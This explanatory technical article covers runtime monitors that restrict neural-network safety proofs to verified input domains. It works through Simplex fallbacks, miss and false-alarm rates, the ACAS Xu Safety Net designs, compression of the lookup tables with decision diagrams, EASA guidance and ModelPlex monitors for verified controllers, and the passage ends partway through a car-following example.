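# Formal guarantees that hold only for inputs a runtime check accepts

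## What a guarantee conditional on an input check says

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Training sets the constants from example data, and the finished network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, into another, such as a steering angle or a score for each possible label. Engineers put networks into aircraft, cars and robots for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a photograph. Networks are hard to trust because their constants have no readable meaning and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, can produce theorems about some networks, but each theorem holds only for a particular set of inputs. Because other inputs also arrive in operation, engineers often run a second program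 that checks every input, lets the network act on the ones it accepts, and passes control to something simpler for the rest.

### Why a proof needs a domain

A proved property of a network has the form "for every input x in the set D, the output f(x) satisfies the condition P", where D is called the verified domain. The restriction to D is needed because P can fail for other inputs. For example, suppose a single neuron takes two inputs, a and b, and computes max(0, 2a − b), and P is the condition that the output is at most 3. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2, and P holds for all of the infinitely many pairs in that square. Outside the square P can fail, since a = 5 and b = 0 give an output of 10.

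Real tools push such ranges through thousands of neurons, or translate the network into constraints and have a solver search D for an input that breaks P. If the solver shows that none exists, this proves P on D without sampling. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call this a deterministic guarantee. A statistical guarantee instead bounds an error rate below some ε with confidence 1 − δ. They estimate that the range-based tools can handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in industrial use have millions. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists two standard examples of properties such tools prove. One is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged. The other is a set of input-output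 conditions on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing collisions between unmanned and other aircraft.

For a network with a few physical inputs, D is easy to write down as a range for distance, a range for speed and so on. Images are harder. If D contained every possible image, nobody would need a check, but most of those images have no right answer, so there is no condition P to prove for them. For example, MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels. About 10^1888 different pictures fit that format, and nearly all of them look like television static. Where somebody can state a condition, such as low confidence on pictures that aren't digits, it tends to be false. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained digit classifiers on MNIST and then fed them 10,000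 pictures of clothing. The classifiers labelled about 4,000 of these as some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Shrinking D to tiny neighbourhoods around known test images makes proofs possible again, but a new image from a moving camera practically never falls inside one of them.

What people care about lies between these extremes. Engineers call it the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and they usually state it in words. For example, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their domain requires a runway with distinctive markings, in full view, in clear daylight, with the aircraft inside a landing cone. Only the cone is defined by numbers (a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a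 roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way, and four more ranges), and there is no formula for "clear daylight".

The network can also be wrong on inputs inside the domain. On the test images that lay inside the cone, the detector still got about one in five wrong by the study's strict standard, nearly the same rate as on the whole test set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain how this can happen. The domain of a car for the European market excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the network may never have learned because the training data held too few examples.

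### The monitor and the fallback

The monitor is the program that accepts or rejects each input. The fallback takes over after a rejection, and can be a simpler controller, a table of precomputed actions, or a manoeuvre such as slowing to a stop. Control engineers used this pattern before it was applied to neural networks. They call it the Simplex architecture, and devised it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems without relying on those controllers for safety. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

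The two controllers need not be equally capable, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the design. The safe controller only has to keep the system out of danger. In Auto GCAS, which stops military jets from flying into the ground, it is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021) that would be unsuitable for flying a mission.

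A classical Simplex monitor checks the physical state of the machine, and sensors can often measure how close that state is to a safety boundary. A monitor that supports a conditional proof tests the network's input, or values inside the network, to determine whether the proof covers the current case. When the input is a camera image of a runway, the monitor has no true runway position to compare against at runtime, because that position is what the system has to estimate.

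Such a monitor can make two kinds of error. A missed alarm occurs when it accepts an input outside D, so the network acts without a proof. A false alarm occurs when it rejects an input inside D, so the fallback replaces a network that would have behaved as proved. These definitions refer to the verified domain, and much of the literature uses others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions, whatever the input looks like. That is the better criterion for a network without a proof. When there is a proof, it also matters whether the input is in D, because the theorem holds only there.

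### How the accepted inputs relate to the verified ones

Let A be the set of inputs that the monitor accepts. What we can claim about the combined system depends on how A relates to D.

In the simplest case, the monitor tests membership of D directly, so A equals D. Missed alarms and false alarms are then impossible, and P holds whenever the monitor lets the network act. If D is a list of ranges, the monitor compares each number with its two limits. The ranges can also apply to activations, the values that neurons inside the network compute, so a few comparisons can test the domain even for an image network. The practical value of the guarantee still depends on correct sensor readings, on the vehicle running the same network the solver checked, and on P being a useful property. For example, a proof that a steering command stays under some limit does not show that the car steers the right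 way.

Sometimes the exact test is too slow or the measurements are too rough, so engineers settle for an A that provably lies inside D. Suppose the proof covers altitudes from 1,000 to 5,000 feet and the altimeter is never off by more than 50. A monitor that accepts only readings from 1,050 to 4,950 never lets through an altitude outside D, so the guarantee still holds for every input it accepts. The only drawback here is that it rejects some good altitudes, such as a true altitude of 1,080 that reads as 1,040.

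The same one-way logic also applies to actions. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the requirement to verify the safe controller beforehand with runtime checks. They prove that the architecture is safe, and in one case study neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16s without collisions even though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

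The third situation is by far the most common with cameras, and it gives a much weaker guarantee. The monitor is a learned or statistical detector, so A only correlates with D. Typically nobody can write D down, so the designers collect examples from it, fit a familiarity score to them, and reject inputs that score too low. These tools are called out-of-distribution detectors. "Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data, a notion that Cheng and colleagues call ambiguously defined. No theorem connects a good score with membership of D, so the proof only probably covers an accepted input, and the claim is no stronger than that probability.

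The rate at which a check misses out-of-domain inputs is hard to estimate. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) point out that designers have plenty of examples from inside the domain but no representative sample from outside it. Designers can therefore measure the false-alarm rate and rank detectors against each other, but they can't measure the absolute miss rate. The paper contrasts this with a check on the GPS position of a car whose sign recogniser is meant for German streets, because anyone can estimate the effect of that check from driving data.

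In the runway study, the detector summarises each image by four properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects images with extreme values. Under strong artificial noise, it caught every image the network got wrong. Under a medium level of frosted-glass blur, it let through about 85% of the images the network got wrong. A detector's miss rate therefore depends on the kind of unusual input, and the next kind may be one that nobody has tested.

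A proof about the detector does not necessarily close the gap. The method in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) guarantees that any pattern it reports as unseen is new, but the guarantee does not cover how many alarms the method fails to raise.

### A bound on the risk

With a detector of this kind the claim about the system has to be a probability, and a short calculation gives it. Every input falls into one of three cases. The monitor accepts it and it lies inside D, so the proof applies and, provided that P rules out harm, nothing bad happens. Or the monitor accepts it although it lies outside D, and harm may follow if the property fails on it. Or the monitor rejects it, and everything depends on the fallback. The cases do not overlap, so the probabilities add up:

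P(harm) ≤ P(input outside D) × miss rate × P(property fails on a missed input) + P(input rejected) × P(fallback fails)

The sign is "at most" because a broken property does not always end in an accident.

Kläs and colleagues published a similar formula. They start from the failure rate that tests show inside the intended scope, add the probability of being out of scope, and subtract what the detectors catch. If a proof brings the failure rate inside the scope to zero, their expression reduces to the probability of being outside times the miss rate, which is the first term above with its last factor set to 1. They chose 1 because infinitely many inputs lie outside the scope and nobody can test a representative sample of them. Their formula has no fallback term, so it treats every detected problem as solved. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) criticises earlier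 work for this same assumption that a fallback, such as a hand-off to a human, is always safe. It instead calibrates its detector so that the whole system meets its constraints with high probability.

Suppose that one input in a thousand lies outside D, that the monitor misses 5% of those, and that the property fails on every missed input. The first term is then 0.001 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.00005, or up to 5 harmful inputs in 100,000. At ten inputs a second, the network handles 36,000 an hour, and the monitor misses about 1.8 harmful inputs in that time. If the monitor also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly rejects about 1,800 inputs an hour, or one every two seconds. Only 36 inputs an hour lie outside D and the monitor catches about 34 of them, so roughly one rejection in 54 is justified.

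The 0.001 is the least well supported of these figures. Kläs and colleagues say there is usually no purely statistical way to obtain it, and they rely instead on fleet data and deliberately pessimistic expert estimates. In their example the figure also grows with time, because road signs and streets change after the designers fix the scope.

### Successive inputs are not independent

When a moving vehicle records ten images a second, consecutive images are nearly identical. If fog puts one image outside D, the next hundred are probably outside too, and a detector that fails to flag the first will probably fail to flag the rest.

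The average of 1.8 missed inputs an hour holds whether or not the misses are independent, but dependence changes how they cluster. Suppose the 36 outside inputs an hour arrive in episodes of 20 seconds, or 200 inputs each. Then one episode occurs about every five and a half hours. If the detector misses 5% of episodes completely and catches the others completely, a missed episode occurs about once in 111 hours and lasts the full 20 seconds. With independent misses, the system would instead have a lapse of a tenth of a second every 33 minutes on average. A car's momentum carries it through a single bad frame, but 20 seconds of them may well cause a crash. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a driving system running at ten frames a second stops perceiving an object, and the longer the monitor takes to detect this, the less room is left for full braking.

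Multiplying miss rates over time is therefore valid only if the misses are independent. At a miss rate of 0.05, two independent misses in a row have a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but if the second image repeats the first, the probability is still 0.05. Estimating risk over a whole mission requires a model of how errors accumulate.

Correlation also weakens the evidence for the rates themselves. Kläs and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 0.002 at 99.99% confidence requires fewer than 149 missed stop signs in 100,000 test images. The calculation treats the images as independent trials, and they list autocorrelation as one threat to it. Dario and colleagues found images of the same runway so similar that they had to split training from validation data by runway. Their 6,410 training images come from 22 runways. Their evaluation still scores its 2,212 test images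 individually, as if they were independent. Those images come from 79 runways, so the sample size for judging how the detector performs on a new runway is closer to 79.

### Safety has to be read with availability

A monitor that rejects every input has no missed alarms, so the first term of the bound is zero and the system is exactly as safe as its fallback. Bensalem and colleagues mention this extreme case, in which the monitored network is safe but performs badly.

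Availability is the share of operating time in which the network, rather than the fallback, is in use. The table continues the worked example for four monitors. It assumes that the fallback fails on one in a thousand of the inputs it handles and returns control to the network as soon as the monitor accepts an input again. The figures for the stricter setting are made up, but they reflect a typical trade of more false alarms for fewer misses.

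| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harm from missed inputs, per 100,000 | Harm from fallback, per 100,000 | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| As above | 5% | 5% | 5 | 5.1 | 94.9% |
| Stricter | 1% | 20% | 1 | 20.1 | 79.9% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The stricter monitor misses one-fifth as many inputs, but it doubles the total risk because it sends four times as many to an imperfect fallback. If the fallback never failed, the stricter monitor would have the lower total risk. So a stricter monitor reduces availability, but nobody can assume it improves safety without measuring how often the fallback fails.

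The assumption that control returns to the network at once is optimistic. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the safe controller stays in charge forever after a switch, and they add a way to return control to the network. Without it, a false-alarm rate of 5% on independent inputs would remove the network from control for the rest of the mission after two seconds on average.

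Measured trade-offs look no better than the invented ones. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three quantities for measuring them: the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the useful operation lost. Dario and colleagues applied all three to their runway detector, counting wrong predictions rather than departures from a verified domain because they had no proof. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. Three monitors in series reduced that to 10.5%, but they also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of the test images, about 39% of those the network got right. The study concludes that this level of availability is too low for safety-critical use.

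On images with the strongest noise, the familiarity detector alone achieved a remaining hazard of 0.000 because it rejected every image. Most of those rejections were right, since the network was wrong on 82% of the images. At the mildest noise level, the detector still rejected practically all of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. Reported alone, the 0.000 would look like a success at both noise levels.

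Exact checks have the same problem. If D is small enough, a solver can prove a very strong property, and a monitor with A equal to D will enforce it without error, but the vehicle may spend most of its time on the fallback. The proof doesn't establish how much time that will be, because it depends on the weather, the traffic and the route, so it has to be measured by running the system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers do this in simulation by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor and recording both the critical failures it averted and its unnecessary interventions.

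## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network backed by a lookup table

Aircraft collision avoidance is unusual because a complete list of the intended answers already exists. ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with given probabilities. They then used the model to compute a cost for every possible instruction, or advisory, in every situation on a grid. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation about once a second and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

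ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part takes six inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, the two speeds, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. A separate table for each previous advisory scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Lower scores are better.

These tables are too big for the hardware. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), put the memory needed at 4 gigabytes or more, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Networks trained to reproduce the tables need only a few megabytes, but they are less accurate when the aircraft needs to turn to avoid a collision. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with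 Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five widely used networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that order a turn.

### How a Safety Net works

A Safety Net combines the network with part of the lookup table. Before deployment, engineers divide the input space into pieces, compare the network with the table on each piece, and store the table's answer wherever the two differ or nobody could prove that they agree. At runtime, a small program called the check module searches the stored entries first. If the current input matches one, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, the network computes the advisory.

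The check module is the monitor, the stored entries are the fallback, and the verified domain is every input without a stored entry. The fallback reproduces the specification exactly, so a false alarm uses some memory but causes no errors. Even if the network were wrong everywhere, the system would still be correct, but it would have to store the whole table.

The design is vulnerable to lost entries because the store lists only exceptions and the network acts by default. If a bug or memory fault deletes an entry, the check module finds no match and the network issues the advisory that the engineers meant to block. The check module and the store therefore need the same care as any other critical flight software.

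### The 2021 study: a proof for each box

The design comes from Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They used the table's grid values to cut the input space into boxes, so that a box is one interval for each input. For every box they tried to prove this condition:

decisions of the network anywhere in the box ⊆ decisions of the table on the box

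The right-hand side is the set of advisories that the table lists at the corners of the box. If all corners have "weak left", the network must output "weak left" at every point inside. If some corners have "weak left" and others "clear of conflict", the network may output either.

The study first ran DeepPoly, a range-based tool, which took about 15 minutes. DeepPoly overestimates the set of possible outputs, so it can prove that the condition holds but not that it fails. The boxes it left as "unknown" went to Reluplex and Planet, two solvers that search for a counterexample. These took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network. DeepPoly was quick where the costs of the advisories were far apart, and the slow cases were mostly those where the table orders an avoidance turn. Any box without a proof went into the store.

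The study covered 304,000 boxes over three inputs: distance, bearing and heading. It fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second, the intruder's at 414, and the time to loss of vertical separation at zero. The full table has twelve values for each speed, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of speed intervals and about 36.8 million boxes. At the same pace, the solvers would need at least 240 days to check them. The study justifies the fixed speeds as the worst case most of the time, since slower aircraft get similar advisories. This is assumed rather than proved, so the proof covers only that pair of speeds.

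The two best networks matched the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries. But at distances above 10,000 feet, about 95% of the entries are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that answer would score as well there. Training and testing both used the full table, and overfitting was encouraged because there were no other entries on which the network could fail. The cost function was hard to approximate because it jumps from 0 to 15,000 at short range.

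The memory sizes are less certain. Christensen and colleagues, citing the 2021 study, give 122 to 218 megabytes for the networks and 162 or 39 kilobytes for the stored part of the table. The network figure looks far too high. Boniol and colleagues put a network of the same shape (six hidden layers of 50 neurons) at 53 kilobytes, so 45 of them would take about 2.4 megabytes. Slides by Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 study, give 3 megabytes. The stored part of the table is small compared with the networks whether the higher or lower figures are right.

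### The 2026 study: a check of every grid point

Christensen and colleagues applied the design to HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories, and each covers a grid of 53,792 points. VCAS has nine networks, one per previous advisory, each covering 4,053,465 points. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the points where its advisory differed from the table's, instead of proving anything about boxes.

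A bigger network takes more memory but leaves fewer exceptions to store, so the study looked for the network that made the total smallest. It varied the number of hidden layers (2, 3, 5 or 7), the neurons per layer (25 to 200), the activation function (the non-linear step each neuron applies) and the training target, and trained every combination five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, beat two newer alternatives that usually do better on other tasks. Networks trained to pick the best advisory left far fewer exceptions than networks trained to reproduce all the costs, by a factor of ten or more for small networks.

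The final systems had these sizes. The last column, which is calculated from the grid sizes and does not come from the study, shows how much memory a plain list would need to store a one-byte advisory for each grid point.

| System | Grid points | Network right on | Networks | Stored exceptions | Total | Plain list of advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 2.05 MiB |
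| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The study reports a memory reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and a little more than one for VCAS. Its baseline is the 4-gigabyte ACAS X table, which covers far more situations and stores a cost for every advisory. Both Safety Nets are larger than a plain list for the same grid. The store takes up most of the memory in VCAS because each exception needs about 280 bytes, including its coordinates and search structure. The study estimates that a tighter encoding would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, slightly smaller than the list. But that list uses one byte per point, and a list using four bits per point would be smaller than the re-encoded VCAS. The study shows convincingly that the construction gives correct answers and fits in the memory of current hardware, but it doesn't show that the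 network is worth using at this scale.

The authors warn against reading the totals as sizes for a certified product. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard goes up to 600 knots. A similarly fine grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

The combined system is fast enough to be practical, returning an answer in 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS on an ordinary processor. At that rate, checking every point in the VCAS grid takes about half an hour, much less computing time than running a solver over boxes.

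### Inputs between grid points

A real aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point. If the grid has bearings of 9 and 18 degrees and the intruder is at 13, a network that matches the table at 9 and 18 can still output anything, because nobody checked it at 13.

Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the check module, so the network never receives an unchecked input. The combined system always issues the advisory that the table lists for that grid point, but that advisory may not suit the real situation. HCAS has 41 bearing values over a full circle, which would be 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. Rounding could then shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which for an intruder 10,000 feet away is a position error of almost 800 feet. The error matters only near a boundary between advisories, where it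 can change "clear of conflict" to a turn advisory or the reverse.

The proof over boxes needs no rounding, since it covers every point inside a proved box. But whether it guarantees agreement with the original system depends on how that system reads its table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original implementations interpolate, meaning that they average the costs of the surrounding grid points and pick the advisory with the lowest average. Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point. Both rules give the same advisory in a box whose corners all have the same one. If "weak left" has the lowest cost at every corner, it also has the lowest cost in any weighted average of the corners. Damour and colleagues found that 87% of their boxes are like this, and a proof for any of these boxes guarantees exact agreement under both rules.

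For the other 13%, the two rules can differ. In an example with invented costs, weak left costs 0 at one corner and 10 at the other, weak right costs 10 and 0, and clear of conflict costs 4 at both. Halfway between the corners, the averages are 5, 5 and 4, so an interpolating system issues "clear of conflict", even though it is not the best choice at either corner. The condition in the 2021 study allows only weak left or weak right in this box, so a network could satisfy the condition everywhere and still differ from the interpolated table.

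| | Proof over boxes (2021) | Check of grid points (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Input the network receives | The measured state | The nearest grid point |
| Agreement established for | All points of each proved box | Every grid point |
| Left open | Which corner's advisory applies in mixed boxes, and other speeds | Whether the rounded state is close enough to the real one |
| Cost | Days of solver time for one pair of speeds | One run of the network per grid point |

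Christensen and colleagues leave an extension of their check to whole intervals for future work.

### The table as the specification

Both studies prove that the system does what the table does, but not that aircraft stay apart, which would require a model of how they move, as in the verified controllers of the next section. Damour and colleagues argue that matching the tables is the right target for certification, because the tables are part of the standard and the authorities have already accepted them. They also object that the ten safety properties researchers usually prove about ACAS Xu networks have no explicit link to that standard.

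Boniol and colleagues tested those properties on the tables themselves. Four of the ten fail on at least one of the five tables, and they confirmed the counterexamples against the original entries. A Safety Net that reproduces the tables perfectly therefore violates these properties too. It's unclear how serious this is, because the properties may be badly written or the tables may contain poor advisories in a few places. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the properties or the tables should count as the ground truth. Damour and colleagues also simulated encounters to compare the network-based design with the original table, in case the authorities find agreement with standardised data insufficient.

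The guarantee also does not cover sensor error. If the measured distance is 500 feet too large, the check module searches for the wrong situation, and the system issues the correct advisory for a position the intruder is not in. Any tolerance for such errors has to come from how the designers computed the table. The 2026 study also assumes that every aircraft carries ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts the aircraft's position, so an intruder without it may never become an input.

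Inputs can also fall outside the table. HCAS stops at a distance of 56,000 feet, while the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 feet for head-on traffic. Rounding to the nearest grid point makes this worse, because every input is matched to some point in the table. Unless another program tests the range first, the system treats an intruder at 70,000 feet as one at 56,000 and issues an advisory anyway. Likewise, it treats every aircraft as flying at 200 feet per second. A Safety Net needs an ordinary range check in front of it, because the store of exceptions does not provide one.

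### What EASA asks of an input monitor

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers this kind of check in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Under Objective EXP-05, EASA expects an applicant to design the system so that it can "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries", where ODD stands for operational design domain. This applies to both the range and the distribution of the inputs. Under neighbouring objectives, EASA also expects the network's outputs and confidence to be monitored, and all three to be recorded.

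The range part is easy to check for collision avoidance, because Pagetti's slides define the domain of ACAS Xu as pre-defined ranges of inputs, which the monitor can test exactly. The distribution part matters when the evidence for a network is statistical, since an error rate measured on one mix of inputs may not hold for another. With a Safety Net, the system still agrees with the table when the mix of traffic changes, because the check covered every grid point. The change only affects how often the system uses the store.

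A camera network has no such list of points, so the distribution part effectively requires an out-of-distribution detector. EXP-05 sets no limit on how many unusual inputs that detector may miss. Applicants must also show that their definition of the domain is complete, as Stefani (2026) explains in a paper on the same collision-avoidance problem. This is much easier with a finite grid than with a phrase such as "clear daylight".

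Christensen and colleagues claim a further advantage under Objective LM-04, which calls for a numerical bound on how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on its training data. They argue that the difference is exactly zero for a Safety Net because it never receives a new input. This is correct for the rounded inputs, but it moves all the uncertainty into the rounding step, which the objective does not cover.

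None of this is binding yet. The concept paper describes itself as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. In 2026 EASA released a Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. An EASA paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 still calls it "proposed". Christensen and colleagues compared the drafts and found that Issue 03 renumbers the objectives their argument depends on without changing their substance. Formal rules are being developed separately. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

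### Exact compression without a network

A network may be the wrong tool for reproducing a table. Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which some image monitors also use to store activation patterns. A binary decision diagram answers a question through a series of yes/no tests on the bits of the input. When two branches lead to identical series of tests, the diagram stores the series once and both branches point to it. The advisory is the same across large regions of the ACAS Xu tables, so much of the diagram can be shared.

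The study encodes each situation as 30 bits and numbers the grid so that neighbouring values differ in a single bit, which lets neighbouring situations share more of the diagram. The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size. For one table, automatic reordering cut it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The C program generated from each diagram matched every entry of its table, so there are no exceptions to store and no check module.

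Each original table takes 944 megabytes, and its diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8. Part of the reduction comes from storing only the advisory and not the costs, but the diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller than the 94 megabytes allowed for a table without costs. The five diagrams together take about 12 megabytes and cover roughly 450 million situations. The HCAS Safety Net uses 4.76 MiB for about 2 million situations, but the comparison is only rough because HCAS is a different function on a coarser grid. On four small embedded computers, a query took 3 to 7 microseconds on average with the diagrams and 72 to 514 with the networks.

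When several intruders are close at once, ACAS Xu combines the costs from each encounter before it picks an advisory. The diagrams can't support this because they store only the best advisory, not the costs. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The DLR Safety Nets have the same limitation, since their networks learn only which advisory is best. The 2021 networks do output costs, but the proof covers only which advisory has the lowest cost, not the result of adding costs from two intruders.

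## Verified controllers with monitors derived from the proof

A Safety Net guarantees that its advisories match a table. To prove that two vehicles never collide, engineers also need equations for how the vehicles move. They combine these equations with the controller's rules in a hybrid system, a model in which some quantities change continuously and others jump when the controller acts. A theorem prover can show that the model stays safe for all time, but a real machine never follows the equations exactly. The proof covers the machine only while it behaves as the model allows, so the verified domain here is a set of behaviours instead of network inputs.

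*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to test at runtime whether a system's behaviour fits its model. The method derives the test from the model inside a theorem prover, which also proves the test correct.

### A water tank, from model to check

Their running example is a tank with water level x and maximum level m. At least every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and sets the net flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The model repeats three steps any number of times:

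1. Choose any flow f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
2. Set a clock t to zero.
3. Let x change at the rate f for at most ε seconds, with x never below zero.

The first step permits a range of flows, so a proof about the model covers every controller that stays within that range. Such a set of permitted actions is called a control envelope.

The proved condition is that a level starting between 0 and m is still in that range after any number of rounds. After t seconds the level is x + f·t. Since f is at most (m − x)/ε and t is at most ε, the tank gains at most m − x, so the level cannot exceed m. The lower limit comes from the third step, which assumes that the level cannot be negative.

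The runtime check has to determine whether two successive measurements fit one round of the model. If x is the old level and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the flow and the elapsed time, the derived formula is:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, and x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, and x ≥ 0, and x⁺ ≥ 0

To derive the runtime check, the prover (KeYmaera X) starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. It reduces the loop to a single round, solves the differential equation, and substitutes the measured flow and time for the unknowns. It proves whatever always holds and leaves the rest as arithmetic to evaluate at runtime. Someone deriving the check by hand could easily make a mistake, such as copying "set the clock to zero" into it as t⁺ = 0, although the clock has moved on by the next measurement.

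Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the first state meets the starting condition and every successive pair of measurements passes the check, every measured state is safe. Passing the check only has to imply that the model allows the behaviour, so the accepted set lies inside the verified domain. Because they evaluate the check with interval arithmetic, rounding errors can cause false alarms but not missed violations.

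For example, suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9 litres, and the controller acts every 2 seconds, so the largest permitted flow is 0.5 litres a second. If the controller sets 0.4, the level should be 9.8 two seconds later. If water that the model does not account for is also coming in, perhaps through a leaking valve, the reading might be 9.9, which fails the check although the tank has not overflowed. A monitor that tested only x ≤ 10 would accept this reading and raise an alarm only after the overflow.

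Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can often catch an error after it occurs and recover, but a car can't undo a collision. A rule such as "stay at least one foot from other cars" therefore has to become a check on the stopping distance at the current speed.

### What the fallback can still repair

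The formula above is the model monitor, one of three that ModelPlex derives. The controller monitor uses only the part about permitted actions. It runs before a command reaches the actuators, so the errors it catches are the easiest to repair. If an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, requests 0.8 litres a second at a level of 9, the monitor discards the request and substitutes an action from the verified model.

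A broken valve is harder to handle, because the model monitor can detect it only after the water level has changed. The prediction monitor therefore tests, before each action, whether any deviation up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe. If the real flow can differ from the requested one by 0.1 litres a second, a request for 0.5 at a level of 9 could bring the tank to 10.2, so the monitor rejects it. It accepts a request for 0.4, which could bring the tank to 10 at most. The guarantee depends on the 0.1 bound, which somebody has to justify from knowledge of the valves. Without such a bound, ModelPlex can still detect deviations when it takes a measurement and start the fallback early, but it can't guarantee that the fallback will be in time.

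The 2018 paper adds a proof that the system stays safe if the fallback replaces a bad command before it takes effect. For a deviation in the physics, the theorem assumes that the fallback acts from the last good state and that the machine follows the model from then on. A real monitor detects the deviation one measurement later, so the theorem does not cover what happens between the last good state and the detection. The paper also widens the models with intervals for sensor and actuator error. Without them, real measurements would almost never satisfy an exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, and the fallback would run most of the time.

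*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with Simplex. Both switch to a safe controller, but ModelPlex derives its switching condition from a proof and checks the system's physical behavior as well as the controller's commands.

### Proving that a network never needs the controller monitor

A controller monitor tests each action of a network as it occurs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that uses the monitor's formula to test all of the network's actions in advance. The method starts from a control envelope already proved safe and from its invariant, a condition that stays true in every round. ModelPlex supplies the formula for permitted actions. A solver then searches the states that satisfy the invariant for one in which the network's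 output breaks the formula. If none exists, every action of the network lies inside the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof applies to the network with no time limit. Methods that simulate the network and the physics together, with guaranteed error bounds, usually cover only seconds of operation.

Their example is a car that follows another in one lane. Full braking is always permitted, while coasting and accelerating are permitted only under certain conditions. For coasting, a suitable condition is

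gap > v·T + v²/(2B)

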